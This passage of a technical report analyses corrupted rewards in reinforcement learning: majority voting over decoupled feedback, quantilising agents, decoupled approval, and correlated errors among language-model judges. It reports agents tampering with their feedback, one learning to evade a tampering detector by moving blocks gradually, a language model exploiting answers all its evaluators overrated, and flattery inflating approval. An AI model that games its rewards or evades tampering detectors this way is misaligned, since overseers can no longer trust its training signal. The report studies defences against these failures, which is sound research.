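The models also often failed to act on their own correct answers. Even when the Qwen models had correctly answered that the source was reversing every result, they chose the option it reported as the winner more than 80 percent of the time when Nik Khah asked them separately which of two new options paid. An RL agent would choose the same way, although the models' other answers matched those of a CR agent. The models are fairly old and had to answer with a single letter and no written reasoning, so newer models that can reason at length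 may do better.

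## Cross-checking rewards by majority vote

Worlds A and B looked identical because the agent could learn about each state's reward only from that state. A robot that can ask someone in the kitchen about the reward for standing in the shower has a second source, which a short circuit in the bathroom does not affect. Everitt and colleagues call such feedback decoupled because an agent in one state can use it to learn about the reward of another. They prove that an agent can learn the whole true reward function if it gets enough decoupled feedback and the number of corrupt states is limited.

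### Decoupled feedback and the observation graph

In the model used so far, each state has one observed reward, R̂(s). In a CRMDP with decoupled feedback, each state s has an observed reward function, R̂ₛ. At each step in s, the agent receives a pair (s′, R̂ₛ(s′)), where s′ is a randomly drawn state and R̂ₛ(s′) is the reward that s′ appears to have from s. If the agent cannot observe the reward of s′ from s, the second entry is blank. For example, a robot in the kitchen might receive the pair (shower, 0).

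An observation graph has an arrow from state s to state s′ whenever the agent can observe the reward of s′ from s. The states with an arrow to s′ are the observers of s′. In ordinary RL, the only arrows are loops from each state to itself, so every state has exactly one observer.

The corruption limit now applies to the state the agent is in when it receives a report. At most q of the risky states are corrupt, and none of the safe states are. Any report received in a corrupt state may be false, whichever state it concerns, while reports received elsewhere are true or blank. In a corrupt shower, the robot could receive false rewards for every room in the house, but the shower would still count only once toward q. A report about the shower that the robot receives in a non-corrupt kitchen is true.

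Everitt and colleagues consider this assumption natural for sensory errors, which depend on the agent's location and not on which state's reward is being reported. A second visit to s still produces the same R̂ₛ(s′). The number of corrupt states must still be limited, because otherwise the agent could not distinguish a world with no corrupt states from one where all states are corrupt in a consistent way, and the no-free-lunch theorem would apply again.

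### Two states that report on each other

Everitt and colleagues compare self-observation with decoupled feedback in the two-state example from the earlier count, where rewards are 0 or 1 and q = 1. In the table, each reward function is a pair, with the reward of state 1 first. The last row is this report's addition.

| Feedback | Reports received in state 1 | Reports received in state 2 | True reward functions that fit |
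|---|---|---|---|
| Self-observation | (0, blank) | (blank, 1) | (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) |
| Decoupled, reports agree | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Decoupled, reports disagree on state 1 | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | (0, 1), (1, 1) |

If the reports from both states are (0, 1), any other reward function would contradict both states' reports, so both states would have to be corrupt. The limit on corrupt states rules this out, so the true reward function must be (0, 1).

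In the last row, the agent knows that one of the two states is corrupt but not which one, so it cannot identify the reward of state 1. It still knows that the reward of state 2 is 1, because both reports agree on that and at least one of them is true. More generally, if q + 1 different states give the same reward for s′, that reward is correct, because at most q of them can be corrupt. The agent cannot count on such agreement in advance, so it needs more than q + 1 observers to guarantee that it can identify the reward.

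### The learnability theorem

The guarantee is Theorem 19 in the longer version of the paper by Everitt and colleagues. It covers any countable class of CRMDPs with decoupled feedback in which the agent can get from any state to any other in finite expected time and at most q risky states are corrupt. Suppose that every state s′ has

- at least one safe observer, or
- more than 2q observers.

Then there is a policy that learns the true reward of every state in a finite expected number of steps. The agent does not have to be able to stay in whichever state it chooses, and high rewards do not have to be common, so two of the three conditions for an easy environment are unnecessary here.

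If s′ has a safe observer, the agent goes to that observer and believes its report, since the agent knows which states are safe. Otherwise s′ has at least 2q + 1 observers. At most q of them are corrupt, so at least q + 1 report the true reward. A false value can appear in at most q reports, so the value with the most reports is the true reward.

An agent can collect the reports by walking at random. It will eventually visit every state s, and if it keeps returning to s, it will eventually draw every s′. Once it has seen all pairs, it can take the majority report for each state, counting each observer once no matter how often it has visited that observer.

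Suppose that no state in the 25-state grid is safe and the agent can observe every reward from everywhere. Each state then has 25 observers, and the condition holds for every limit up to q = 12. At q = 12, self-observation left more than 16 million possible reward functions when rewards could only be 0 or 1, whereas the vote leaves one. The guarantee fails at q = 13, where the mirror argument also starts to apply for 25 states.

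### Why 2q observers are not enough

Everitt and colleagues prove that having more than 2q observers is sufficient. It is also necessary if s′ has no safe observer and the agent must allow for every true reward function and every way of corrupting up to q risky states. The following argument for necessity is this report's own.

Suppose that s′ has 2q observers, divided into two groups of q. The reports from one group give the reward of s′ as x, and those from the other give it as y. All reports about other states are true. The true reward could be x, with the second group corrupt, or y, with the first group corrupt. Both possible worlds have q corrupt states and always produce the same reports, so an agent cannot tell them apart, whatever policy it follows. If s′ has fewer than 2q observers, the same argument works with smaller groups.

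Suppose at most two rooms can be corrupt (q = 2), and the robot receives reports of the shower's reward in four rooms. If the reports are 0 in the kitchen and hallway but 1 in the bedroom and the shower itself, either pair of rooms could be corrupt. A fifth report, in the study, breaks the tie because three rooms then agree on the value, and they can't all be corrupt.

The division into equal groups is the worst case, and four observers are often enough. A value for the reward of s′ fits the reports about s′ if at most q of them contradict it. For q = 2 and no safe observers, this gives:

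| Observers of the state | When the reports about it determine its reward |
|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | Never |
| 3 | Only if all three agree |
| 4 | Unless they split two against two |
| 5 or more | Always |

*The Consensus Trap* (2026) proves a similar barrier for groups of agents that answer the same question when some of the agents are corrupted. If a rule uses only the final answers and treats all agents and all answers alike, it cannot both favour the right answer whenever fewer than half of the agents are corrupted and do as well as a coin toss when corrupted agents have a bare majority. With two possible answers, exchanging the right and wrong ones turns a corrupted minority into a corrupted majority, but the rule treats both cases the same way and so favours the wrong answer in the second. The paper's own method avoids this barrier by letting agents revise a shared line of reasoning before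 there is an answer. It makes progress if honest agents repair more of the reasoning than corrupted ones damage.

### The same idea in error correction

The repetition code, which engineers use to protect messages against transmission errors, works by the same arithmetic (the comparison is this report's own). The sender transmits each bit 2q + 1 times and the receiver takes the majority, which corrects up to q errors in each bit's copies. With q = 2, a 1 is sent as 11111, and a receiver who gets 11010 still decodes it as 1. Four copies would be too few, because 1100 could be either 1111 or 0000 with two errors.

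With extra observers, the true reports for two different reward functions differ in more places than they do under self-observation. If two reward functions differ only in the reward of s′, their true reports differ at every observer of s′. If they also differ in other states, the reports still differ at least at those observers. The smallest distance between any two reward functions, measured by the number of differing reports, is therefore the smallest number of observers of any state. An agent can correct q errors only if this distance exceeds 2q.

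A transmission error spoils one copy of one bit, whereas a corrupt state can spoil its reports about every state it observes. This does not weaken the vote, because the corrupt state contributes only one report to each decision. It can even help the agent, because if one of a state's reports is provably false, the state is corrupt and the agent can ignore all its other reports.

### Excluding states already shown to be corrupt

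Everitt and colleagues remark that an agent could identify the corrupt states one after another and exclude them, which would give a similar theorem under slightly weaker conditions. They do not spell these out, but a short calculation shows how much exclusion can save (this and the example below are the report's own). Suppose that s′ has m risky observers and the agent has already shown that f of them are corrupt. Of the m − f that remain, at most q − f are corrupt, so a majority vote among them works if

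m − f > 2(q − f), which is the same as m > 2q − f.

Each exclusion reduces the required number of observers by one. If the agent has found all q corrupt states, one other observer is enough.

In the earlier tie over the shower, q = 2 and the robot hears that the shower is worth 0 in the kitchen and hallway, but 1 in the bedroom and the shower itself. Suppose the kitchen also has five observers. In four of them the robot hears that the kitchen is worth 0.8, but in the fifth, the shower, it hears 0.1. The majority vote on the kitchen shows that the shower is corrupt. At most one of the shower's other three observers is then corrupt, and the robot hears 0 in two of them, so the shower is worth 0. The bedroom's report was therefore false, and the robot now knows both corrupt rooms and can believe every report it receives in the others.

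This is consistent with the result for 2q observers. In the two worlds of that argument, the corrupt states give false reports only about s′, so no other vote can reveal that they are corrupt. If such selective corruption is possible, no weaker condition on the observation graph guarantees that the agent learns every reward.

Exclusion can still help by luck, when a corrupt state gives a false report about a state with many observers. It can also support a better guarantee if the designers know something about the form of the corruption. For example, a short-circuited sensor might show 1 for every state the robot asks about. The robot could then detect the fault if it can ask, from the place with the faulty sensor, about one state it knows to be worth less than 1.

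### What cross-checking does for the CR agent

If each of the ten states in the earlier example observed all ten, at least eight of them would report the true reward of state 10, and the CR agent could tell worlds A and B apart. Theorem 20 of Everitt and colleagues turns this into a result about regret. Under the conditions of the learnability theorem, the regret per time step of the CR agent tends to zero:

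Reg(M, CR agent, t) / t → 0.

The proof compares the CR agent with a simpler policy. That policy first walks at random until it has learned the true reward function. It then runs UCRL2, an algorithm by Jaksch, Ortner and Auer that has a proven regret bound in ordinary MDPs. If N is the expected time for learning the rewards and D is the diameter, meaning the expected number of steps between the two states that are furthest apart for an agent taking the best route, the simpler policy has a regret of at most

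N + c·D·|S|·√(t·|A|·log t) + √t,

where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions and c is a constant of about 42. The policy can lose at most 1 per step while it learns, which gives the N. The middle term is the regret of UCRL2 when its guarantee holds, and the √t covers the small probability that it does not. All three terms grow more slowly than t.

Under its own prior b, the CR agent's expected regret cannot exceed that of the simpler policy. If its regret grew in proportion to t in some environment μ, its expected regret would too, because b(μ) is greater than zero. For large t, its expected regret would exceed the bound, which is a contradiction.

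The same comparison also shows how a bad prior weakens the guarantee (this consequence is the report's own). In an environment μ, the proof limits the CR agent's regret to the bound above divided by b(μ). An agent that gives the true environment a probability of one in a million may therefore have up to a million times as much regret as the bound. For a finite class, this changes only the constant. In an infinite class, b(μ) can be arbitrarily small, so the proof as written establishes the result for each environment separately, but not for the maximum over the class that appears in the theorem.

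### How long learning takes

The proof of the learnability theorem also gives an explicit value for N:

N = 4·D·|A|^(2D)·|S|³.

The agent walks at random, and the proof relies on it occasionally taking a good route. The best route to a state s takes at most D steps on average, so by Markov's inequality it takes at most 2D steps with probability at least one half. The agent picks the same actions as that route for 2D steps with probability 1/|A|^(2D), so the expected time to reach s is at most 4·D·|A|^(2D) steps. On each visit, the agent draws the needed state s′ with probability 1/|S|, which multiplies the time by |S|. Adding up the times for all |S|² pairs gives the formula.

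For the 5×5 grid from the experiments of Everitt and colleagues, with five actions (four moves and staying put) and a diameter of 8 moves from corner to corner, the formula gives

4 · 8 · 5¹⁶ · 25³ ≈ 7.6 × 10¹⁶ steps.

At a million steps per second, this would take about 2,400 years. Both this figure and the following estimate for a sensible agent are this report's own. An agent that knows the map can walk through all 25 tiles in turn and stay on each until it has drawn all 25 states, which takes about 95 draws per tile. The whole tour takes fewer than 2,500 steps. The agent could also stop checking a state once q + 1 tiles had given the same reward for it.

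This upper bound therefore proves that learning takes finite time, but it is almost no help in estimating how long. The regret bound has the same limitation. Even without N, its middle term is smaller than t in this grid only after about eight billion steps, and until then the bound doesn't rule out the largest possible loss.

### Four sources of feedback

Everitt and colleagues apply the two conditions to four ways of learning a reward. The first is ordinary RL. The second is cooperative IRL, where the agent watches a supervisor act in the agent's current state. The third is learning values from stories, where the agent learns which outcomes people value from news reports, novels or films. The fourth is a version of semi-supervised RL in which a human occasionally gives the agent a careful evaluation of some situation.

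| Source of feedback | Observers of a state s′ | Verdict of Everitt and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RL | Only s′ itself | The conditions hold only if no state is corrupt |
| Cooperative IRL | States from which s′ is a few steps away | Often too few observers |
| Stories | Every state where the agent can hear a story about s′ | More than 2q observers is realistic |
| Semi-supervised RL | Safe states, such as the laboratory | A safe observer for every state is realistic |

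In their conference version, Everitt and colleagues describe IRL as a borderline case. When a supervisor chooses one action over another, the agent learns that the states the chosen action leads to are worth at least as much as the alternatives, so it learns mostly about nearby states. By this report's own count, an interior tile in the 5×5 grid can be reached within one step from five tiles, itself included, but a corner tile from only three. If those were the only observers, the condition would hold for every tile at q = 1 but not at q = 2. Even this count is generous, because a supervisor's choice gives only a comparison between states, not a number to vote on. A later section covers Everitt and colleagues' example of a corrupt state misleading a cooperative IRL agent.

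Stories can describe any state, and an agent can hear them in many places. Everitt and colleagues imagine an agent that finds a state where every story it hears is about its own greatness. Under the theorem, the many true reports from elsewhere would outvote this false one. This works only if most of the places where the agent hears stories are uncorrupted, and it would fail if many observers shared the same error.

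Semi-supervised RL does not need a majority. If the agent can return to the laboratory and receive there a correct evaluation of any state, it can learn every reward even when all the risky states are corrupt, so the value of q does not matter. The verified record that Nik Khah gave to language models has the same function as a report from a safe state. However, the theorem assumes that the agent uses such a report correctly, and those models did not always do so.

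All four verdicts depend on observation graphs that Everitt and colleagues describe informally. They say they inferred the graph for their cooperative IRL example only heuristically, and they list a general method for inferring such graphs as an open question. Their experiments compare ordinary RL with quantilising agents and do not include decoupled feedback. So the theorem is sound, but the claim that stories or human evaluations satisfy its conditions in practice was an untested judgement at the time.

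Everitt and colleagues recommend combining sources, noting that people learn their values from pleasure and pain, watching others, stories and their parents' evaluations. Under the theorem, another source helps if it adds new observers or a safe observer. A second channel in the same corrupt state adds nothing to the vote because, under the assumption, every report received there could be false.

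Everitt and Hutter (2018) point out in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners* that the sources also differ in when they can provide a check. A supervisor's actions can give the agent information about a state before it goes there, human comparisons between past events provide it only afterwards, and stories can provide it at either time. If a situation merely looks good, a learned reward model could therefore withhold a high reward until data from other, trusted situations confirm that it is good.

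### Decoupled feedback without a vote

A later method uses decoupled feedback without any limit on the number of corrupt states. In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) train an agent on a supervisor's approval of individual actions. This approval already takes long-term consequences into account. At each step the agent draws two actions independently from its policy, carries out one, and asks for approval of the other.

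In this model, every state may be corrupt, but the corruption can only add a fixed number to whatever approval the agent receives there. Suppose that pressing a button adds 10 to the score. An ordinary learner sees a higher score when it presses the button and learns to press it again. With decoupling, the extra 10 goes to whichever action the agent asked about. If two actions deserve approvals of 3 and 1, the agent sees 13 and 11 while the button is down, and the difference is still 2. Uesato and colleagues prove that this corruption does not change the expected learning update of their policy-gradient method. A sensor that always shows the maximum, as in the shower, falls outside this assumption because it erases the differences between actions.

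They tested the method in a simulated three-dimensional room where an agent collects apples. The environment stores the agent's feedback as the distance between two blocks that the agent can push. A standard RL agent tampered with the blocks in 78 percent of episodes and collected almost nothing. A policy-gradient agent that received approval for the action it had just taken tampered in 18 percent. The decoupled version tampered in 6 percent, the same rate as an agent that learned from true rewards the blocks could not alter. Most of the improvement over standard RL therefore appeared with the switch to maximising approval one step at a time, before decoupling was added. Each figure is an average over only two training runs, and the approval came from a network trained on the true rewards, which is probably more consistent than human supervisors would be.

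## When cross-checking fails

A majority vote finds the true reward of a state if more than 2q states observe it and at most q states are corrupt. The designers have to choose q before they know what will go wrong, so the vote can fail even though the theorem is correct. Suppose a house robot can ask about the reward for standing in the shower in five places: the kitchen, the hallway, the bedroom, the study and the shower itself. The true reward is 0, and the designers assume that at most two of these places are corrupt. (The house examples in this section are this report's own.)

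### One fault in several rooms

The robot gets its answers in the bedroom, the study and the shower through the same wireless relay. The relay breaks and turns all three answers into 1. The robot receives 0 in two places and 1 in three, so the vote gives the shower a reward of 1. This one fault has corrupted three states, and q is a limit on corrupt states rather than failed devices, so the vote can go wrong even if the designers were right that no more than two devices would ever fail at once.

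If up to f faults can occur and each can reach up to g rooms, q has to be f·g, and the vote needs more than 2·f·g observers. With one fault that reaches three rooms, the shower would need seven observers. Designers who know the wiring can use fewer by giving each relay one vote. If the kitchen and the hallway have their own relays, the three relays vote 0, 0 and 1, and the robot gets the right answer. This works whenever there are more than 2f relays, however many rooms each one serves. Everitt and colleagues do not list this case as an open question, and their theorem covers it if q is large enough.

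### Errors about the state itself

Now suppose that all the relays work, but the shower leaks into the flat below and nobody in the house knows. Wherever the robot asks, people tell it that standing in the shower is worth 0.9. The five reports agree, but they are all false. A state is corrupt if any report received there may be false, so all five places are corrupt. A sixth observer would only add another false report. A safe laboratory would not help either if the evaluators there didn't know about the leak.

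Everitt and colleagues intend their assumption only for sensory errors, and say that a supervisor's misjudgements and irrational actions probably need different assumptions. They point out that methods for ordinary CRMDPs, such as the quantilising agent, still apply in these cases. In the house, for example, if the robot combines the five reports into one observed reward of 0.9 for the shower, the leak makes only one state corrupt, as in the original model. The robot can't identify the shower's true reward, but a small q still limits how many rewards are false.

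### Wrong locations and new faults

The vote also relies on the robot knowing where it is. Suppose q = 1, the only observers are the kitchen, the hallway and the shower, and only the shower is corrupt. The robot's location sensor shows "kitchen" in both the kitchen and the hallway. In the shower, it shows "shower" on some visits and "hallway" on others. The robot therefore records the true reward of 0 from the kitchen only, and the false reward of 1 from both the hallway and the shower. The false value wins even though the limit on corrupt states holds. Mistaking the shower for the laboratory would be worse, because the robot would then believe a single false report without any vote.

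Everitt and colleagues list this as an open problem, asking what happens if the state is hidden or if the signal about the current state can itself be corrupt. Later work on Q-learning covers corrupted observations of the next state.

Everitt and colleagues also leave open what happens when corruption changes over time or the agent can influence it. For example, a robot that leaves the shower dripping wet may short-circuit the sensor in every room it enters. If it walks into the kitchen and the hallway before asking anyone there, three of its five reports will be false, although only one place was corrupt at the start. A robot that asked in every other room before its first shower would get the right answer, but the random walk in the proof of the learnability theorem does not ensure this order. They also mention the more extreme case of an agent that builds a "delusion box" around itself,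 so that it observes only what it wants to observe.

### How often language models make the same mistake

Developers of language models often rely on something like this vote. They may train a model on scores from a reward model, a network that predicts human ratings, or from a judge, a language model asked to assess answers. Several judges can check one another as several rooms can, as long as the judges do not share the same faults.

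Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on one public leaderboard, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions on another. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42 percent of the time on the first leaderboard and 60 percent on the second. Random choice among the wrong answers would have given about 13 and 33 percent. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did accurate models, even those from different companies. A judge that shares a misconception with the model it assesses will mark the wrong answer as right, and the judges in the study tended to overrate models less accurate than themselves.

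The overlap can be even larger in a specialised field. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent of the questions, but voting could not identify which one.

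Some pairs of models give the same wrong answers much more often than others. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) measures how often two models give the same wrong answer in cases where at least one of them is wrong. For four example pairs on a set of difficult science questions, the share ranged from 2.1 to 46.5 percent.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured what such overlap costs a panel. Nine models from seven families had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the majority of 100 human annotators decided which label was correct. Kohli then used a formula from survey statistics to estimate how many independent judges the panel was worth:

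n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)·φ),

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between the errors of two judges. If the errors are independent, φ is 0 and the panel is worth all k judges. If the judges always err together, φ is 1 and the panel is worth one. On the main set of 1,000 items, φ was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, when fewer than one such item would have been expected if their errors were independent. When the judges were unanimous, they were still wrong 9.1 percent of the time. The panel's accuracy was 72.0 percent, about the same as its best member's 71.8 percent and far below the 94 percent that Kohli predicted for independent judges. The more sophisticated ways of combining votes that were stable across datasets closed at most 11 percent of such gaps.

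Some of these errors may be defensible, because the human annotators often disagreed with each other. But on the 179 items where at least 80 percent of the annotators agreed, the panel was still worth only 2.7 judges. In a separate test, where the judges chose the better of two responses, it was worth 2.0.

Better models do not solve the problem. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of responses. Each judge chose the better response in 91 to 93 percent of the pairs, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. By Kohli's formula, the three were equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. The errors of five small open models had a correlation of only 0.20 on the same pairs. Adding these models to a panel of six frontier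 models doubled its effective size from 1.9 to 3.8 because they made different mistakes. But they also made many more mistakes, so the mixed panel was right on 91.5 percent of the pairs, slightly less than the 93.3 percent for GPT, Claude and Grok alone.

### What shared errors do to q

To apply the limit q to a panel of judges, one can treat an answer as the state whose reward is in question and the judges as its observers (this comparison and the calculations from it are this report's own). A vote among nine judges can tolerate four wrong ones. In Kohli's main test, an average of about 2.9 of the nine judges were wrong per item, which is within that tolerance, but all nine were wrong on 51 items, so q would have to be 9 to hold for every item. The effective q depends on how many judges can fail together, which an average error rate does not measure.

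Adding more judges of the same kind does not help, because the number that fail together grows with the panel. Suppose that with probability 0.39 all judges give the same verdict, that otherwise they judge independently, and that each judge is wrong 32 percent of the time in either case. This matches the average error rate and correlation in Kohli's test. As the panel grows, voting removes the independent errors but not the shared ones, so the panel's error rate never falls below 0.39 · 0.32, or about 12 percent. Kohli's panel was wrong on 28 percent of the items, so the model, if anything, understates the error rate.

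One also cannot put the effective number of judges into the condition for the vote. Hossain and colleagues warn that this number does not predict the accuracy of a majority vote. Suppose five of nine judges share a rare blind spot. The average correlation may be low, but the five outvote the other four whenever the blind spot matters, just as the three rooms on one relay outvoted the other two. Hossain and colleagues found that when errors are concentrated in such a subgroup, the measured correlation can fall while the majority becomes less reliable. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) cites a related result, that correlations between pairs of models do not determine how often all of them fail together.

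Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find out which judges fail together. They also used such examples to choose among several voting methods. On eight datasets about factual accuracy, their procedure chose majority vote every time, so in those cases it offered a safeguard but no improvement over majority vote.

Shared errors matter even more during training, because the learner searches for answers that score well. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a language model learned from the combined judgement of several evaluators. Its accuracy on school mathematics problems rose at first, then fell with further training even as the reward from the evaluators kept rising. The model had apparently found wrong answers that all the evaluators scored highly.

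*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) argues that averaging reward models, for example from different training runs, mitigates reward hacking, and derives how fast the average converges. This is consistent with the experiment because averaging cancels errors that vary between reward models but not errors they all share, which a learner can still exploit.

### Why decoupled approval removes an incentive to tamper

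Voting does nothing to discourage an agent from creating corrupt states when false rewards benefit it. Uesato and colleagues designed decoupled approval for this problem. Let a be the action that the agent carries out in state s, s′ the state that follows, and k the action it asks about, which it draws separately from its policy π. If δ(s, k) is the supervisor's true approval of k, the agent receives

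δ(s, k) + c(s′),

where c(s′) is a fixed amount of corruption in the new state. The agent can tamper only through a, the action it carries out.

In ordinary approval learning, a and k are the same action, so the agent learns to maximise its approval plus the corruption it causes. If the corruption is large enough, the agent prefers to tamper. When the agent draws k separately, the corruption does not depend on the action the agent is asking about. In the earlier example of a button that adds 10, suppose the action that deserves 3 is doing the dishes and the one that deserves 1 is pressing the button. If the agent presses the button half the time, ordinary approval learning gives average scores of 3 for the dishes and 11 for the button. With decoupling, both actions get an average bonus of 5, so doing the dishes scores higher, with 8 against 6 for the button (the numbers are this report's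 own).

The same independence explains why the expected policy-gradient update stays correct. Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy's parameters directly, and after each answer they move them by an amount proportional to

(δ(s, k) + c(s′)) · ∇ log π(k | s),

where ∇ log π(k | s) is the direction that makes k more likely. Since a and k are independent, the expected contribution of the corruption is

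E[c(s′)] · E[∇ log π(k | s)] = 0.

The second factor is zero because the probabilities of all actions must sum to 1, so the policy can't make every action more likely at once.

Q-learning needs an extra correction. While the agent favours the button, it both presses it and asks about it more often. Over training as a whole, questions about the button therefore coincide with false bonuses, even though at each step the agent chooses what to do and what to ask about independently. Uesato and colleagues correct for this by making larger updates for actions that the agent seldom asks about. They ran each method 100 times in a small example with two states. The agent favoured the right action more than 80 percent of the time in 98 runs with the correction, 15 without it and none with ordinary approval learning.

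### What decoupled approval assumes

The supervisor's approval has to be accurate, even about the long-term consequences of actions the agent never takes. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that this may be harder for people than judging what actually happened. They also consider the assumption of a fixed addition too strong for many real situations, because it rules out actions that raise approval specifically for themselves, which they call self-aggrandising. For example, a robot might flatter its owner in a way that makes the owner approve of flattery.

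As an example of what can then go wrong (this report's own), suppose the correct score is 3 for the dishes and 1 for flattery, but flattering the owner adds 10 to the owner's approval of flattery only. If the agent flatters with probability p, its average score for flattery is 1 + 10p, which exceeds 3 when p is above 0.2. The agent therefore learns to flatter more if p starts above 0.2, and to stop if it starts below. Ordinary approval learning would give flattery a score of 11 at any p, so decoupling still helps if the agent rarely flatters at first. Uesato and colleagues similarly suspect that a guarantee may be possible when self-aggrandising actions are rare enough, but they leave the proof to future work.

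Decoupled approval and voting therefore handle different errors. Voting requires a limit on the number of corrupt states and enough observers. When both conditions hold, it can correct any false report, including one from the stuck sensor that defeats decoupled approval, and it recovers the true reward. Decoupled approval requires neither a limit nor a second observer, and it works even if the agent's own actions cause the corruption, but it recovers only the differences between actions. Neither method can correct a supervisor who doesn't know about the leak under the shower.

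### The experiments of 2020

Uesato and colleagues ran their experiments in the REALab simulator. In the apple-collecting task with the movable feedback blocks, small apples were worth 1 each and a large apple behind a locked door was worth 10. The agent could open the door by standing on a sensor, but taking the large apple ended the episode, so the best plan was to collect the small apples first. The researchers counted an episode as tampering if the true and observed feedback ever differed by more than 10.

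| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard RL | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard RL with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Q-learning from approval | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled Q-learning without the correction | 19% | 10.2 |
| Decoupled Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Policy gradient from approval | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Standard RL with incorruptible true rewards | 6% | 14.8 |

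The approval agents without decoupling tampered only when they came across the blocks on their way to the apples. They maximised approval one step at a time, so they had no reason to look for chances to tamper. Decoupling made tampering less frequent for both kinds of learner, but the policy-gradient agents' return rose by only 0.3, which is within the variation between the two training runs. The assumption about corruption did not strictly hold in this environment, so the low tampering rates go somewhat beyond what the theory guarantees.

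The tampering detector was a network trained on labelled examples of tampering and honest behaviour. It lowered the agent's reward when it detected signs of tampering, and ended the episode when it estimated the probability of tampering to be above 50 percent. It caught every episode in which a standard RL agent that had not trained against it tampered. But an agent that trained against it eventually learned to move the two blocks alternately, a little at a time, and in 46 percent of episodes it tampered without the detector ending the episode. The language model that learned to mislead several evaluators at once followed the same pattern.

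Two further tests gave mixed evidence for decoupling. The first used 1,000 small random environments where the assumption about corruption held. The decoupled policy-gradient agent reached at least 80 percent of its supervisor's return in all of them, while the version without decoupling did so in 35 percent. In the other test, a second REALab task, the supervisor penalised tampering, and all the approval agents tampered in only 1 to 3 percent of episodes, with or without decoupling.

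Decoupling does not address a kind of error found in the language-model experiments of 2026. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, the evaluators overrated certain answers because of their content. If the model submitted one answer and asked for a score on another, the evaluators would presumably overrate the second just as much, and the model would still learn to produce it (this inference is the report's own).

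## Choosing well without knowing which states are corrupt

Majority voting needs several observers for each state, and decoupled approval needs a supervisor who can judge actions the agent has not taken. An agent in ordinary RL has neither, but it can still limit the damage from any small set of corrupt states, usually by picking at random among many states that look good.

### The quantilising agent

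Everitt and colleagues define a quantilising agent by a threshold δ below 1. The agent walks at random until it has visited every state at least once. It then picks a state uniformly at random from the set

S^δ = {s : R̂(s) ≥ δ},

goes there and stays. If 20 rooms in a house have truly high rewards and the shower only appears to, the robot ends up in the shower once in 21 times.

The idea comes from Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on AI safety. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduces her proposal with the example of a program that must make money on the stock market, regardless of whether it causes a crash. Her agents, which she called quantilizers, optimise only to a limited degree.

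For corrupt rewards, Everitt and colleagues prove a regret bound (their Theorem 23). It applies to easy environments, where the agent can reach and stay in any state and high true rewards are common. If at most q of the n states are corrupt and the threshold is δ = 1 − √(q/n), the average regret per time step is in the long run at most

1 − (1 − √(q/n))².

The proof has two steps. Every state in S^δ has an observed reward of at least δ, and at most q of these states are corrupt. In the worst case the corrupt ones are worth 0 and the others exactly δ. The agent therefore expects at least δ(1 − q/|S^δ|) per step, where |S^δ| is the number of states in the set. No policy can earn more than 1 per step, so the regret is at most

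1 − δ(1 − q/|S^δ|).

The second step uses the condition that high rewards are common, which gives S^δ at least (1 − δ)n members. With u = 1 − δ and x = q/n, the guaranteed reward becomes

(1 − u)(1 − x/u) = 1 + x − u − x/u.

A larger u lowers the threshold, so the agent accepts lower rewards. A smaller u leaves fewer states to choose from, so corrupt states can make up a larger share of them. The expression is largest at u = √x, where it equals (1 − √x)², which gives the theorem.

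The published proof does not address the difference between true rewards, which the condition concerns, and observed rewards, which the agent uses to select states. A corrupt state can also hide a high reward and so shrink S^δ. The bound still holds, by an argument that is this report's own. Suppose H states truly have a reward of at least δ, a of them are corrupt and show less, and b worthless states falsely show more. The agent then picks a good state with probability (H − a)/(H − a + b). If a + b = q and H is larger than q, this probability is lowest when a = 0 and b = q. It is then H/(H + q), which still exceeds the 1 − q/H in the proof. If some states are safe, n should count only the risky ones, because the condition on high rewards does not cover safe states.

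The bound depends only on the share of corrupt states:

| Share of corrupt states | Threshold δ | Regret per step at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.97 | 0.06 |
| 1% | 0.90 | 0.19 |
| 4% | 0.80 | 0.36 |
| 25% | 0.50 | 0.75 |

In the earlier example with 1,000 states, two of them corrupt, the RL and CR agents had a worst-case regret of 0.999 per step, while the quantilising agent's regret is at most 0.09. When the share of corrupt states, q/n, is small, the bound is roughly 2√(q/n), so designers must remove three quarters of the corrupt states to halve it.

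Once more than about 8.6 percent of the states are corrupt, the bound is worse than the regret from choosing a state at random (this comparison is the report's own). Above that share the bound exceeds 1/2, while a random choice has a regret below 1/2 in every easy environment, including the earlier one with ten states. The agent may do better than the bound, since the proof assumes that every corrupt state is worth 0 and every other chosen state is worth only δ.

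Choosing at random protects the agent when the corrupt states coincide with the states it would otherwise prefer. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that it would gain nothing if the environment scattered the corrupt states at random. They compare the agent with Quicksort, a sorting method that is fast on most lists and slow on a few. A programmer who cannot rule out the slow lists can shuffle every list before sorting it, so that no particular list is reliably slow.

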